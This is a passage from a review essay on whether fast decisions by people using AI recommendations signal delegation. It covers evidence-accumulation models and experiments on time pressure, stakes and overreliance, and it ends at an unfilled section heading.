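Huang and colleagues show how one might fit the model to real records, using a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI output. With the AI's output, she took about a third less time per case and got 15 cases fully right instead of 17. The AI alone got 14. In the fitted model, verification accounts for 91% of her remaining time, but this is because the researchers assume that she delegated every case and then verified the AI's answer. The same times would also fit a clinician who read every image herself, but a little faster. Huang and colleagues present the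 exercise as an illustration of the method, and it can't show whether she delegated.

A person can miss more errors with advice even when she trusts it as much as she should and bears all the consequences of her decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who knows exactly how informative the advice is and can then investigate further, which takes effort. If there are only two possibilities, such as a genuine or a fraudulent claim, advice never makes her decisions worse on average. With three or more it sometimes does, because it can leave her sure enough to skip an investigation that she would have done without it and that would have led to better decisions. She is still better off once her saved effort is counted, but anyone who looks only at her speed and errors would probably conclude that she trusted the system too much.

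### When trust leaves checking unchanged or adds to it

In Lijo's model, a user who distrusts the system checks for longer because she has to use its output. When people can discard the output, doing so is quicker than checking it. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper about readers of scientific work, readers can ignore a paper, trust it or verify it. Verifying is the best choice only when reliability is in a middle range, and if it takes too much effort, it is never strictly the best choice. A claims handler who distrusts her system may likewise dismiss its recommendation in a second and decide the claim herself. She would then spend no time checking, even though the usual reason for not checking is trust.

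Some models don't tie checking to reliability. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often operators in a simulated flight should look at an automated task while they handle others. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Under Lijo's model, an operator should look less often at a more reliable system, but doing so would depart from the best strategy in this one.

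Machine advice can also make people work harder. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a decision maker with limited attention who receives a machine's input. According to a trade-press summary, Workplace Insight's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases workload for people*, the input improves accuracy but can increase mental effort. For example, a claims handler might be nearly sure that a fire claim is genuine, then see a recommendation to refuse it. If she respects the system, she goes back to the file to find out what she missed, whereas she would simply approve the claim if she thought the system was useless.

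## Three causes of a faster decision in models of evidence gathering

In Lijo's formula, the handler sets her checking time before she opens the file. Psychologists who study quick choices use models without a planned time, in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough. Her decision time depends on how fast the evidence comes in, how much of it she wants and which answer she was leaning towards at the start. A recommendation could make her faster by changing any of the three, so a faster decision could have quite different causes.

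The best known of these is the drift diffusion model. It represents the evidence so far as a point moving along a line between two boundaries, at 0 and a. For a claims handler, the upper boundary might mean paying a claim and the lower one refusing it. Everything she reads moves the point a little. If the claim is genuine, the point moves up on average, but single steps can go either way because the evidence is noisy (an honest claimant may have filled in a form badly). She decides as soon as the point touches a boundary.

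Four quantities determine how long this takes and how often she is right:

- The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the point moves towards the correct answer. *A perspective on neural and cognitive mechanisms of error commission* links small drift rates to difficult tasks.
- The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the boundaries. A cautious person sets them far apart and so needs more evidence.
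- The starting point, z, shows which way she leans before she has looked at the case. Halfway between the boundaries means no leaning.
- Non-decision time covers everything in the recorded time that isn't gathering evidence, such as taking in the screen and pressing a key.

If the upper boundary is the correct answer and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, then

P(correct) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

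mean time = (a·P(correct) − z) / v

The second formula is easier to derive. The point starts at z and ends at a if she is right and at 0 if she is wrong, so on average it travels a·P(correct) − z. Dividing this by its average speed gives the mean time. The first formula follows because the average of e^(−2vx), where x is the position of the point, stays the same as the point moves. The effects of the drift and the noise on this average cancel. The quantity starts at e^(−2vz) and ends at e^(−2va) if she is right and at 1 if she is wrong, so e^(−2vz) = P·e^(−2va) + (1 − P), and solving for P gives the formula.

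### The same speed for three reasons

A handler with a = 2, z = 1 and v = 1 who works without a recommendation is right 88% of the time. Her decisions take 0.76 units of time on average, not counting non-decision time. The units could be seconds in a laboratory task.

Now she gets a recommendation, and her mean time drops to about 0.44. She may have started closer to the recommended answer, or become less cautious and set her boundaries closer together. Or the system may have given her better information, for example by highlighting the document that settles the claim, which would raise her drift rate.

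| | a | z | v | Mean time, right advice | Accuracy, right advice | Mean time, wrong advice | Accuracy, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 (no advice) | 88% (no advice) | – | – |
| Head start | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 97% | 0.79 | 64% |
| Less caution | 1.42 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.43 | 81% | 0.43 | 81% |
| Better information | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.44 | 99% | 0.44 | 99% |

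When the recommendation is wrong, her head start is toward the wrong answer, so she begins 0.5 from the wrong boundary instead of 1.5. She gets only 64% of claims right and takes slightly longer than she would without help. The other two rows don't change, because the less cautious handler isn't leaning either way and the highlighted document is useful whatever the system recommends. Accuracy on wrong advice therefore distinguishes the three handlers, even though their mean times on right advice are almost identical.

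Splitting the times by answer also helps. With the head start, accepting a recommendation takes 0.42 on average and rejecting one takes 0.99, while in the other two cases acceptances and rejections are equally fast. But with the head start, accepting takes 0.42 on average whether the recommendation is right or wrong. In this model, once a supervisor knows that she accepted, knowing how long she took doesn't help the supervisor judge whether she should have.

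A head start isn't a mistake in itself. If recommendations are right with probability p, the best head start is

ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2v)

which comes to 0.5, the value in the table, when the system is right about 73% of the time. With such a system, and recommendations that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, she gets 88% of all claims right, exactly as many as without it, and her mean time falls from 0.76 to 0.53. She has saved time at no cost in accuracy while still assessing the claims. If the system is right 90% of the time, the best head start is 1.1, which takes her past the boundary before she has read anything. This makes sense, because she normally decides once she is 88% sure, and the recommendation alone makes her 90% sure. Delegation in the strict sense is then a head start taken to its limit.

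*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their criterion towards an aid's diagnosis, but by less than would be best.

The handler may also reach a drift rate of 2.24 by treating the recommendation itself as evidence throughout the decision. When the recommendation is right, it adds 1.24 to the drift rate of 1 that she gets from the file, and she would be indistinguishable from the well-informed handler in the last row of the table. When it is wrong, it subtracts 1.24 and leaves her with a drift rate of −0.24, so the evidence seems on balance to favour the wrong answer. She then takes 0.98 on average and is right only 38% of the time.

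### Copying some of the time

None of these handlers simply copies a recommendation. Researchers usually add copying to such a model as a mixture. On some claims the handler enters the recommended answer without gathering evidence, and on the rest she decides as she would alone. Suppose she copies on 43% of claims. Copying adds no decision time, so her mean decision time is 57% of 0.76, or about 0.43. She is right on 93% of claims when the recommendation is right and on 50% when it is wrong.

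The recorded times should then form two clusters. If non-decision time is always 0.3, the copied decisions all take 0.3 and the others average 1.06. In practice, people vary in how quickly they read a recommendation and press a key, so the times for copied decisions would spread out and overlap with the others. About 19% of the decisions she makes herself also take less than 0.6. A supervisor who counted every decision under 0.6 as copied would be wrong about one in five of them, even though the mixture account is true in this example and the cut-off is sensible.

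The clusters are hard to find when there are few decisions. Decision times from a single process are skewed, and 40 or 50 of them can easily fall into two clusters by chance. A mixture of easy and difficult claims also produces two clusters, even when no one is copying.

Accuracy when the advice is wrong can distinguish the copier from the handler with a head start only if there are enough wrong recommendations. On claims with wrong recommendations, the copier is right 50% of the time and the handler with a head start 64%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 100 such claims. If a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, that requires about 1,000 decisions by the same person.

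A conference abstract, *Is it auto or manual?*, reports some evidence for separate clusters, though these are clusters of people, not decisions. Participants judged which way a field of moving dots was drifting, with recommendations from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Without help, they were right about 95% of the time on easy trials and 55% on hard ones. In one experiment, the recommendation appeared automatically after a short delay. The response times suggested at least two groups, one that quickly agreed with the recommendation and another that laboriously tried to combine it with the evidence from the dots.

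Agreeing quickly was a good policy on the hard trials, where the recommendation was right 70% of the time and participants alone were right 55% of the time, but it would have been a poor policy on the easy trials. In the other experiment, participants had to ask for the recommendation. Raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% made them ask more often on the easy trials, which they could nearly always get right alone.

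### Advice as a push or a brake

Researchers fit a model to each person's answers and the full spread of their decision times to find out which quantity a recommendation changes. Several have used the linear ballistic accumulator, a relative of the drift diffusion model. In this model, each possible answer has its own tally of evidence, which rises in a straight line, and the first tally to reach its threshold determines the answer. *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* compares this to a horse race.

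A model with two tallies can separate two effects of a recommendation that a model with a single moving point can't. A recommendation to pay might speed up the tally for paying, which modellers call excitation, or slow down the tally for refusing, which they call inhibition. Excitation can produce an answer by itself, but with inhibition alone the person still needs evidence from the case before either tally reaches its threshold.

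In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues define over-reliance as a recommendation providing enough excitation to trigger a response without any from the case. This is very close to implicit delegation, and it applies whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

In one study, 24 people watched pairs of aircraft on a simulated air traffic display and had eight seconds to decide whether each pair would come too close. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half of them with recommendations that were right 90% of the time. Accuracy was 94% when the recommendation was right, compared with 89% on comparable trials without help. When the recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell to 73% and correct answers were slower. In the fitted model, inhibition explained this pattern, so by the study's definition participants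 had not handed over their decisions. They were slower to reject a recommendation, but they still needed to look at the aircraft before accepting one.

The scoring gave participants a strong reason to look for themselves. A correct answer earned one point and accepting a wrong recommendation lost nine, so a participant who copied all 600 recommendations in a block would have got 540 right and 60 wrong, for a score of zero. Participants did not know the exact weights, but the researchers had told them that they would lose far more by accepting wrong advice than by rejecting right advice. The result could well be different in an office that rewards speed.

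How people use an aid also depends on its reliability. *Automated decision aids* (2023) reports another air traffic experiment, in which the recommendations were right either 75% or 95% of the time. People mainly treated the less reliable aid as an advisor. With the more reliable one, they gathered evidence directly from the recommendation, and those who did this more also reported more trust. These two findings together are about as close as these models have come to measuring delegation, but they don't show delegation in the strict sense, because a recommendation can speed up the build-up of evidence for a choice without being enough to decide it.

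*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* summarizes this line of work as showing that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. This fits the calculation above, in which accepting outright becomes sensible once the system's accuracy exceeds the confidence the handler normally requires.

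### Caution and leaning

Other studies find the effect of advice elsewhere in the model. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed people X-rays with a recommendation, "fractured" or "not fractured", and asked whether they agreed. The advice supposedly came from an AI in one block and from people in the other. Those people were described as other participants in the first experiment and as trained radiologists in the second. Each experiment had 46 participants, recruited online, who saw 196 images per block.

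Responses to AI advice were slower, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the fitted model, higher thresholds, meaning more caution, accounted for the difference. The model showed no difference in the rate of gathering evidence or in the leaning towards agreement, although the times alone could also have suggested that participants found AI advice harder to weigh or leaned against it. The support for higher thresholds was weaker in the second experiment, where the estimate for one type of response was slightly in the opposite direction.

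Participants also leaned towards agreeing before they had weighed the image, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. This initial leaning was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between AI and human advice. Participants still judged the advice to some extent. In the first experiment they agreed with 82% of right recommendations and only 26% of wrong ones, while someone who copied every recommendation would have agreed with both equally often.

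The fitted model lets the thresholds differ between trials with right and wrong advice, which is questionable because participants could not know which kind of trial they were on until they had examined the image. The modelling guide rules out such thresholds as circular in its main example. The comparison between AI and human advice is safer, since participants knew from the start of a block whose advice they were getting.

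Van Rossum's master's thesis, *Under Pressure* (2025), fitted a drift diffusion model to the decisions of 74 people who judged patterns resembling QR codes. They received advice from an AI or a human that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The advice mainly moved the model's starting point. Participants leaned more towards agreeing when the advice was better and when they were under time pressure. When they had enough time, poor AI advice made them lean towards disagreeing.

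Advice appears as a change in the rate of gathering evidence in the air traffic studies, but mostly as a head start in van Rossum's thesis. Differences in the tasks and models may fully explain this, but studies of bias that involve no advice disagree in the same way. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, a bias in the drift fit the data better than a bias in the starting point, while the best model in *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* had both.

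This difference determines whether taking longer helps. Suppose an office persuades its handlers to be more careful, and they double the distance between their boundaries from 2 to 4. On wrong recommendations, the handler with a head start of 0.5 goes from 64% correct to 95%, because she now gathers enough evidence to overcome it. The handler who counts the recommendation as evidence throughout goes from 38% to 28%, because she spends longer on each claim and the wrong recommendation keeps adding to her evidence during that time.

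*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) assumes the first kind of influence, proposing that fluent AI output pushes users' starting point close to acceptance and that interfaces should include deliberate obstacles to move it back to neutral. It suggests fitting drift diffusion models to test this. If the AI's recommendation mainly affects the drift, resetting the starting point would do little.

A higher drift rate doesn't prove that the system supplied better information either. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. In half of the 400 trials, they falsely told participants that an AI was adapting the task to their performance and stress. Participants had a higher drift rate and a shorter non-decision time in those trials, even if they had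 read that the system made performance worse. Believing that an AI is helping may make people try harder, which would speed up their decisions without any delegation or help.

### Decisions that last minutes

All of these tasks took seconds, and Strickland and colleagues recommend this class of model for "speeded binary choice decisions". Deciding an insurance claim fits that description poorly. In its simple form, the model has a constant drift rate, but a handler may read three pages with no useful evidence and then find a police report that settles the matter. She may also stop to request a document, or choose a third answer, such as paying part of the claim.

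Errors in estimating non-decision time matter more when decisions take longer. In the X-ray experiments, non-decision time was under 0.2 seconds, so these errors hardly mattered. *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) fitted a drift diffusion model to the choices of 102 students, who read 30 short scenarios and used a slider to indicate whether they would rather ask an AI or a person for guidance. The estimated non-decision time was about 2.4, presumably in seconds. The model did not let it vary between scenarios, so the extra time needed to read a longer text could have been mistaken for greater caution or slower evidence gathering. The main result was that the drift favoured AI for factual questions and people for social ones, with almost no initial bias toward either. Differences in reading time can't easily explain why the preferred source changed with the type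 of question, but they could have distorted the estimates of how strongly students preferred it.

For a claims handler, non-decision time would include the time she spends interpreting the system's output. If a model treats non-decision time as constant, the time saved by a clearer explanation would be wrongly attributed to a change in how she decides.

Strickland and colleagues note that reliable estimates depend on the number of decisions per person rather than the number of people. Their participants each made 2,400 decisions in two sessions of about 90 minutes. At ten minutes per claim, a handler would need 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, to make as many. In that time the handler would gain experience, and the insurer may well update the system. Pooling the claims of many handlers would be quicker, but it could make an office where a few people copy everything look like one where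 everybody copies a little.

When decisions are slower, researchers can ignore the times and model only the answers. Benk and Miller did this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) with 290 people, who each judged, for 20 sets of 16 words, whether a given theme was present. Some got a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and others got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Decisions took 28.9 seconds on average with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with the tools alone. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably.

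Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell the two kinds of case apart from how readily they answer yes. If H is the share of present themes that a person reports and F the share of absent themes that she wrongly reports, her criterion is

c = −½ (Z(H) + Z(F))

where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A lower criterion means that she needs less evidence to say yes. People with a plain recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than people working without AI, while those who had only the exploration tools did not differ reliably from them. Knowing more about the subject improved people's ability to tell the cases apart but didn't protect them from the shift.

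The criterion measures a leaning towards one answer, so the nearest equivalent of a lower criterion in the drift diffusion model is a starting point closer to yes or a drift in that direction. The researchers describe it as a lower threshold for evidence, but it isn't the same as the narrower boundaries of the less cautious handler. It also isn't a leaning towards whatever the AI recommends, because a person who copied every recommendation would have the AI's criterion, which could be higher or lower than her own. The lower criterion and the 20 seconds saved are therefore compatible with copying but don't establish it.

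## Experiments that measure both decision time and reliance

If speed is a sign of delegation, people who decide faster should also follow wrong advice more often. Correct advice can't reveal delegation, because a person who copies a correct answer and a person who works it out enter the same thing. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong, and recorded how long participants took and how much they relied on it. In some experiments participants worked at their own pace, and in others the researchers hurried them or slowed them down.

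### Working at one's own pace

For *Raising the Stakes*, David Johnson asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from images of virtual creatures. They judged 40 images alone, then the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an AI that was right about 28 of them. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and that too many mistakes would cost them some or all of a £1.50 bonus. He told the other group that the disease was life-threatening and that £4.50 was at risk.

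Participants with more at stake took longer to decide with the AI's help, but they also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Some of these mistakes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because there were only two possible diagnoses and anyone who misread an image that the AI had also got wrong would give the same answer. Johnson therefore did a second analysis of only the cases where the participant's first-round answer had differed from the AI's.

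In the low-stakes group, participants kept their earlier answers more often when they took longer to decide, whether those answers were right or wrong. If a participant who took an average amount of time had a 50% chance of keeping a right answer against wrong advice, taking one standard deviation longer would raise that chance to about 76%. When the advice was right, a 50% chance of switching to it would fall to about 37%. Participants therefore tended to follow the AI when they decided quickly, which is the assumption behind using speed as a sign of reliance.

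The link between decision time and resisting wrong advice disappeared in the raised-stakes group. In the low-stakes group, each extra standard deviation of time multiplied the odds of resisting wrong advice by 3.09. Raised stakes multiplied that effect by 0.32, for a product of about 1, so time made no difference in the raised-stakes group. These estimates don't support the abstract's description of participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

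Johnson suggests that the images left people unsure of their own judgement, and that under pressure they deferred to the AI. If so, some of the long decision times reflected doubt. The extra agreement is hard to explain as a strategy for keeping the bonus. Someone who copied every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time and, under the terms Johnson had announced, would have lost the whole bonus in the raised-stakes group but only about a third of it in the low-stakes group.

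Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also raised the stakes with money. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice that was right half the time. Normally a right answer earned 50 cents. When a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but overall accuracy hardly changed. With the penalty, participants who saw no explanation, or one written by ChatGPT, resisted wrong advice slightly less often, although the effect of pressure was not statistically reliable. In both experiments, people who had more to lose spent more time but did not use the advice any better.

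Personality may matter too. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, such as the claim that pregnant women should eat for two. Participants could click to see an AI's verdict, which was wrong for four of the ten statements, and click again to see its explanation. A questionnaire measured buckpassing, the tendency to leave decisions to others, on a scale from 0 to 12.

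Each extra point of buckpassing was associated with spending 0.4 seconds less on an explanation, out of an average of 14 seconds, and with a higher rating of how much participants thought they had relied on the AI. Both associations are in the direction we would expect if speed were a sign of reliance, but they are small. Someone one standard deviation above the average for buckpassing would spend about 2.4 seconds less on an explanation than someone one standard deviation below it. By comparison, people who rated their knowledge of nutrition as below average took about 4 seconds longer than those who rated it as above average. All the characteristics in the model together, including age and education, explained only about 2% of the variation in reading time, so nobody could identify the buckpassers from their reading times.

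The reading times also leave out some of the people who may have delegated most. Participants looked at the AI's verdict for 30% of the statements but opened the explanation for only 23%. Someone who read "myth", believed it and moved on has no reading time. Because Mei and colleagues measured reliance by asking participants about it, the result doesn't show whether quick readers followed more wrong verdicts.

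The clearest support for a link between speed and reliance comes from an earlier working paper, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, so that he could score their judgments against the candidates' real test results. Recruiters worked with a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and they knew which kind they had.

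Recruiters with better AI spent less time on the CVs, were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and were less accurate than recruiters with weaker AI. Dell'Acqua could observe which parts of an application each recruiter opened and how long they took, and he reports that recruiters with better AI put in less effort. So the time they saved probably came at least partly from looking at less of the application, rather than from reading the same material faster.

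Because recruiters were assigned an AI at random, the difference in its quality must have caused the difference in their behaviour. This fits the argument that people check less when they expect fewer errors. But the results are group averages, so they don't show that a particular recruiter's fast decisions were the ones she copied from the AI. The more experienced recruiters tended to make their own assessments, which helped them when the AI was weak but hurt them when it was perfect, since any departure from its advice was then a mistake.

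### Deadlines

Researchers can also make people decide faster and see whether they follow wrong advice more often. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and rules about which medicines treated them, so every case was a small logic puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted accepting a second-best or wrong recommendation as overreliance.

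In the second of two experiments, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Half saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when it ran out, although they could carry on after that. One group had no AI. A second group saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, and a third saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mix of these three arrangements.

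| | Time per alien, no timer | Time per alien, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 s | 44 s | – | – |
| AI first | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 76 s | 54 s | 50% | 44% |

With the timer, the participants who saw the AI first took little more than half as long and accepted many more bad recommendations. Their speedup may not mean that they handed over their decisions to save time, because the participants without AI also halved their time and had nothing to delegate to. The accuracy of those without AI fell from 66% to 51%, so they were presumably doing the same work more hastily. Participants in the group with the random mix sped up by 22 seconds but did not accept more bad recommendations.

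A deadline can therefore create a correlation between speed and reliance without anyone choosing to delegate. Suppose an insurer gives half of its claims handlers a quota, and the results match those of the participants who saw the AI first. Handlers with the quota take 41 seconds per claim and follow 59% of bad recommendations, compared with 76 seconds and 41% for those without it. Suppose also that within each half, the faster handlers follow no more bad recommendations than the slower ones. If an analyst pools the records, fast decisions will seem to go with overreliance because most of them come from handlers with a quota. The pooled records would look much the same whether those handlers had stopped reading the claims or had read them and settled on an answer too soon.

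Accepting the recommendations under the timer was not obviously a mistake, either. A second-best medicine earned half a point, and the researchers had asked participants to be accurate and to treat as many aliens as possible. With the AI shown first, average scores fell only from 0.77 points per alien without a timer to 0.74 with one. Since people took much less time with the timer, this works out at roughly 1.1 points a minute instead of 0.6.

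A deadline can still affect people after it is removed. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, alternating between having a timer and not having one. After a block with the timer, they stayed fast in blocks without it. Similarly, a claims handler who approves claims quickly in a quiet week may have picked up the habit during a busy one.

Haduong and Smith also tested a deadline in one part of their experiment, where participants earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Participants averaged 20 seconds per review instead of 30, although they could have taken longer. One described delegating the decision: "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

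That comment describes only part of the results. The deadline made participants who saw explanations worse at resisting wrong advice, but also less likely to switch to right advice. If they had simply deferred to the AI more, they would have accepted more right advice too. Accuracy fell reliably under time pressure, but the changes in reliance could have been due to chance.

An experiment with a chatbot found even less sign that hurried people follow more bad advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave 485 people seven puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot on six of the puzzles, and it had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some and the tempting wrong answer on others. About half of the participants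 had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

Participants who consulted the chatbot followed 74.6% of its wrong answers without the time limit and 72.3% with it. They followed 80.3% of its right answers without the limit and 67.4% with it. Some people may have run out of time, since they had only 30 seconds to read a puzzle, type a question and read the reply. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit affected people's use of right and wrong answers differently.

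Their pooled analysis of all three experiments, which covers cases where participants consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, gives a different impression. Time pressure roughly tripled the odds that a participant followed the wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle correctly, although the estimate is very imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88). The percentages they give imply that following the wrong answer rose only from about 76% to 80%. Rejecting it and solving the puzzle correctly fell from about 18% to 6%, while rejecting it and still getting the puzzle wrong rose from about 6% to 14%. So most of the change came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but no longer had time to find the right one themselves.

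Shaw and Nave list response times among the outcomes they analysed, but their main text gives no results for them, so it doesn't show whether people who followed the chatbot's wrong answers were quicker than people who rejected them. This matters because Shaw and Nave infer that people didn't scrutinise the answers only from the fact that they followed them. Without the chatbot or a time limit, participants got only 47% of the puzzles right, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones many people would have reached by themselves. Some of those who "surrendered" may therefore have thought about the puzzle, made the usual mistake and seen the chatbot give the same answer.

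These mixed results may arise because a deadline pushes people towards whatever lets them finish soonest. That would mean accepting a recommendation that is already on the screen, or keeping their own answer if they have already given one. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues that fits this explanation. Giving people less time to reconsider their first answer after they saw the AI's advice usually made them rely on the advice less, while cutting the time before the first answer had no consistent effect. But in the alien experiment, overreliance rose slightly under the timer even among people who had answered first, so the explanation can't be complete.

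### Slowing people down

If hasty acceptance is the problem, making people slow down might solve it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) introduced cognitive forcing to AI advice. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its output. Swaroop and colleagues report that people in that study overrelied less when they had to answer before seeing the recommendation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

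The alien experiments tested the same arrangement, with mixed results. Under the timer, participants who answered first took 14 seconds longer than those who saw the AI first, and their overreliance was 44% rather than 59%. Without the timer, overreliance was 36% rather than 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that logic puzzles make people think hard anyway, so cognitive forcing has less effect.

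Without the timer, people who solved the puzzle before they saw any advice took 79 seconds, and people who had the advice from the beginning took 76. A supervisor could not have told from these total times which group had made their own judgement first. Swaroop and colleagues mention an earlier study by Fogliato and colleagues that also found no difference in time between the two arrangements.

Other researchers have changed the amount of time directly. Rastogi and colleagues found that more time reduced anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one sees. Swaroop and colleagues describe that study as allowing people more time for the task, but Haduong and Smith describe it as delaying the AI's advice. With more time for the task, a claims handler could check a recommendation she has already seen, whereas a delay would let her form a view before seeing it.

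Neither a forced delay nor having to answer first ensures that a reviewer uses the added time to think about the case. If the system disables the "approve" button for 20 seconds, she can read the claim or ignore it. An approval that used to take 8 seconds will take at least 20 either way, so the delay may remove suspiciously short times from the log without reducing delegation. Having to answer first at least requires her to produce something, but she could enter a guess and then change it to whatever the system recommends. Entering an answer twice also takes up part of the added time.

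Whether the extra time improves a decision seems to depend on the person and the case. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants in their second experiment into two equal groups by how many bad recommendations they accepted. Among those who had the timer and the random mix of arrangements, the people who overrelied more scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same both ways but took longer when they had to answer first. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it divides one condition into rather small groups.

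Extra time may not be enough to overcome a wrong recommendation, even when people choose to take it. In a study of clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues, as summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, people spent longer on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong but were still less accurate on them than on other cases. They may have noticed a problem without being able to identify it. Those cases may also have been difficult for everybody.

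Feedback on mistakes may help people resist wrong advice more than extra time does. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants for each right answer and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the rest, and followed slightly more of its right answers. They got the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. But participants got no such feedback during the main task in the experiments by Johnson and by Haduong and Smith, where higher stakes made people slower but no better at resisting wrong advice. Extra time may not help a handler who never finds out which of her approvals were mistakes.

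### Fast people and fast decisions

A link between speed and reliance can mean that people who generally decide quickly follow more wrong advice, or that the same person follows more wrong advice when she decides quickly. Most of the evidence compares different people, but a supervisor who wonders about one eight-second approval by a handler who normally takes a minute needs evidence that compares the same person's fast and slow decisions.

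The alien experiments suggest that overreliance is fairly stable within a person. People who accepted more bad recommendations than others in the first ten minutes usually also did so in the last ten. Swaroop and colleagues report that people who overrelied more decided faster on average, with and without the timer.

The strength of this relationship is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports a correlation of −0.04 with a p-value of 0.0008 under time pressure, and −0.02 with a p-value below 0.0001 without it. With 138 people, a correlation of −0.04 would have a p-value of about 0.64, which is no evidence of a link. If the p-values are right, the correlations must have been around −0.3, and speed would account for roughly a tenth of the variation in overreliance between people. The printed numbers may be regression slopes rather than correlations.

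Evidence on the same person working at different speeds is more limited. In the first alien experiment, everyone worked both with and without the timer. People who saw the AI first took 39 seconds per alien with the timer and 48 without it. They accepted 56% of bad recommendations with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, since the timer could have caused both the faster decisions and the higher acceptance rate.

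*Raising the Stakes* comes closer because it analyzes individual decisions. But its published model uses a single measure of time for everybody, so it doesn't separate slow people from slow decisions. The pattern in the low-stakes group could mean either that people resisted wrong advice more when they took longer than usual or that habitually slow people resisted it more.

The link between decision time and reliance across people can run in the opposite direction from the link within one person's decisions. Suppose one handler averages 20 seconds per claim and follows 60% of wrong recommendations, while another averages 60 seconds and follows 30%. Both slow down and rely more on the system when a claim confuses them. The first handler follows 50% of wrong recommendations in the faster half of her decisions and 70% in the slower half, and the second follows 20% and 40%. The faster handler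 therefore overrelies more than the slower one, even though each handler overrelies less in her own faster decisions. A supervisor who reviewed the second handler's quickest approvals would be checking the decisions in which she was least likely to have followed a wrong recommendation.

To separate the two, researchers would have to compare each person's decision times with her usual time on similar cases, using only cases where the advice was wrong, and they would need many such cases per person. Johnson's participants each saw 12 wrong recommendations. Haduong and Smith's also saw 12, but only four under each kind of pressure, and participants in the food study could see at most four. These are enough to compare groups, but far too few to tell whether any one participant's fast decisions were the ones she handed over.

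## Time spent interpreting the system's output

As the water-damage example showed, the time a handler spends interpreting the system's output can hide a drop in the time she spends on her own assessment. She may be reading the system's written reasons or trying to guess the reasons behind a bare recommendation.

Experiments can measure how often time spent interpreting the output hides a fall in the time people spend on the decision itself. The most useful ones give some people a bare recommendation, others the same recommendation with reasons, and others no recommendation.

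### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

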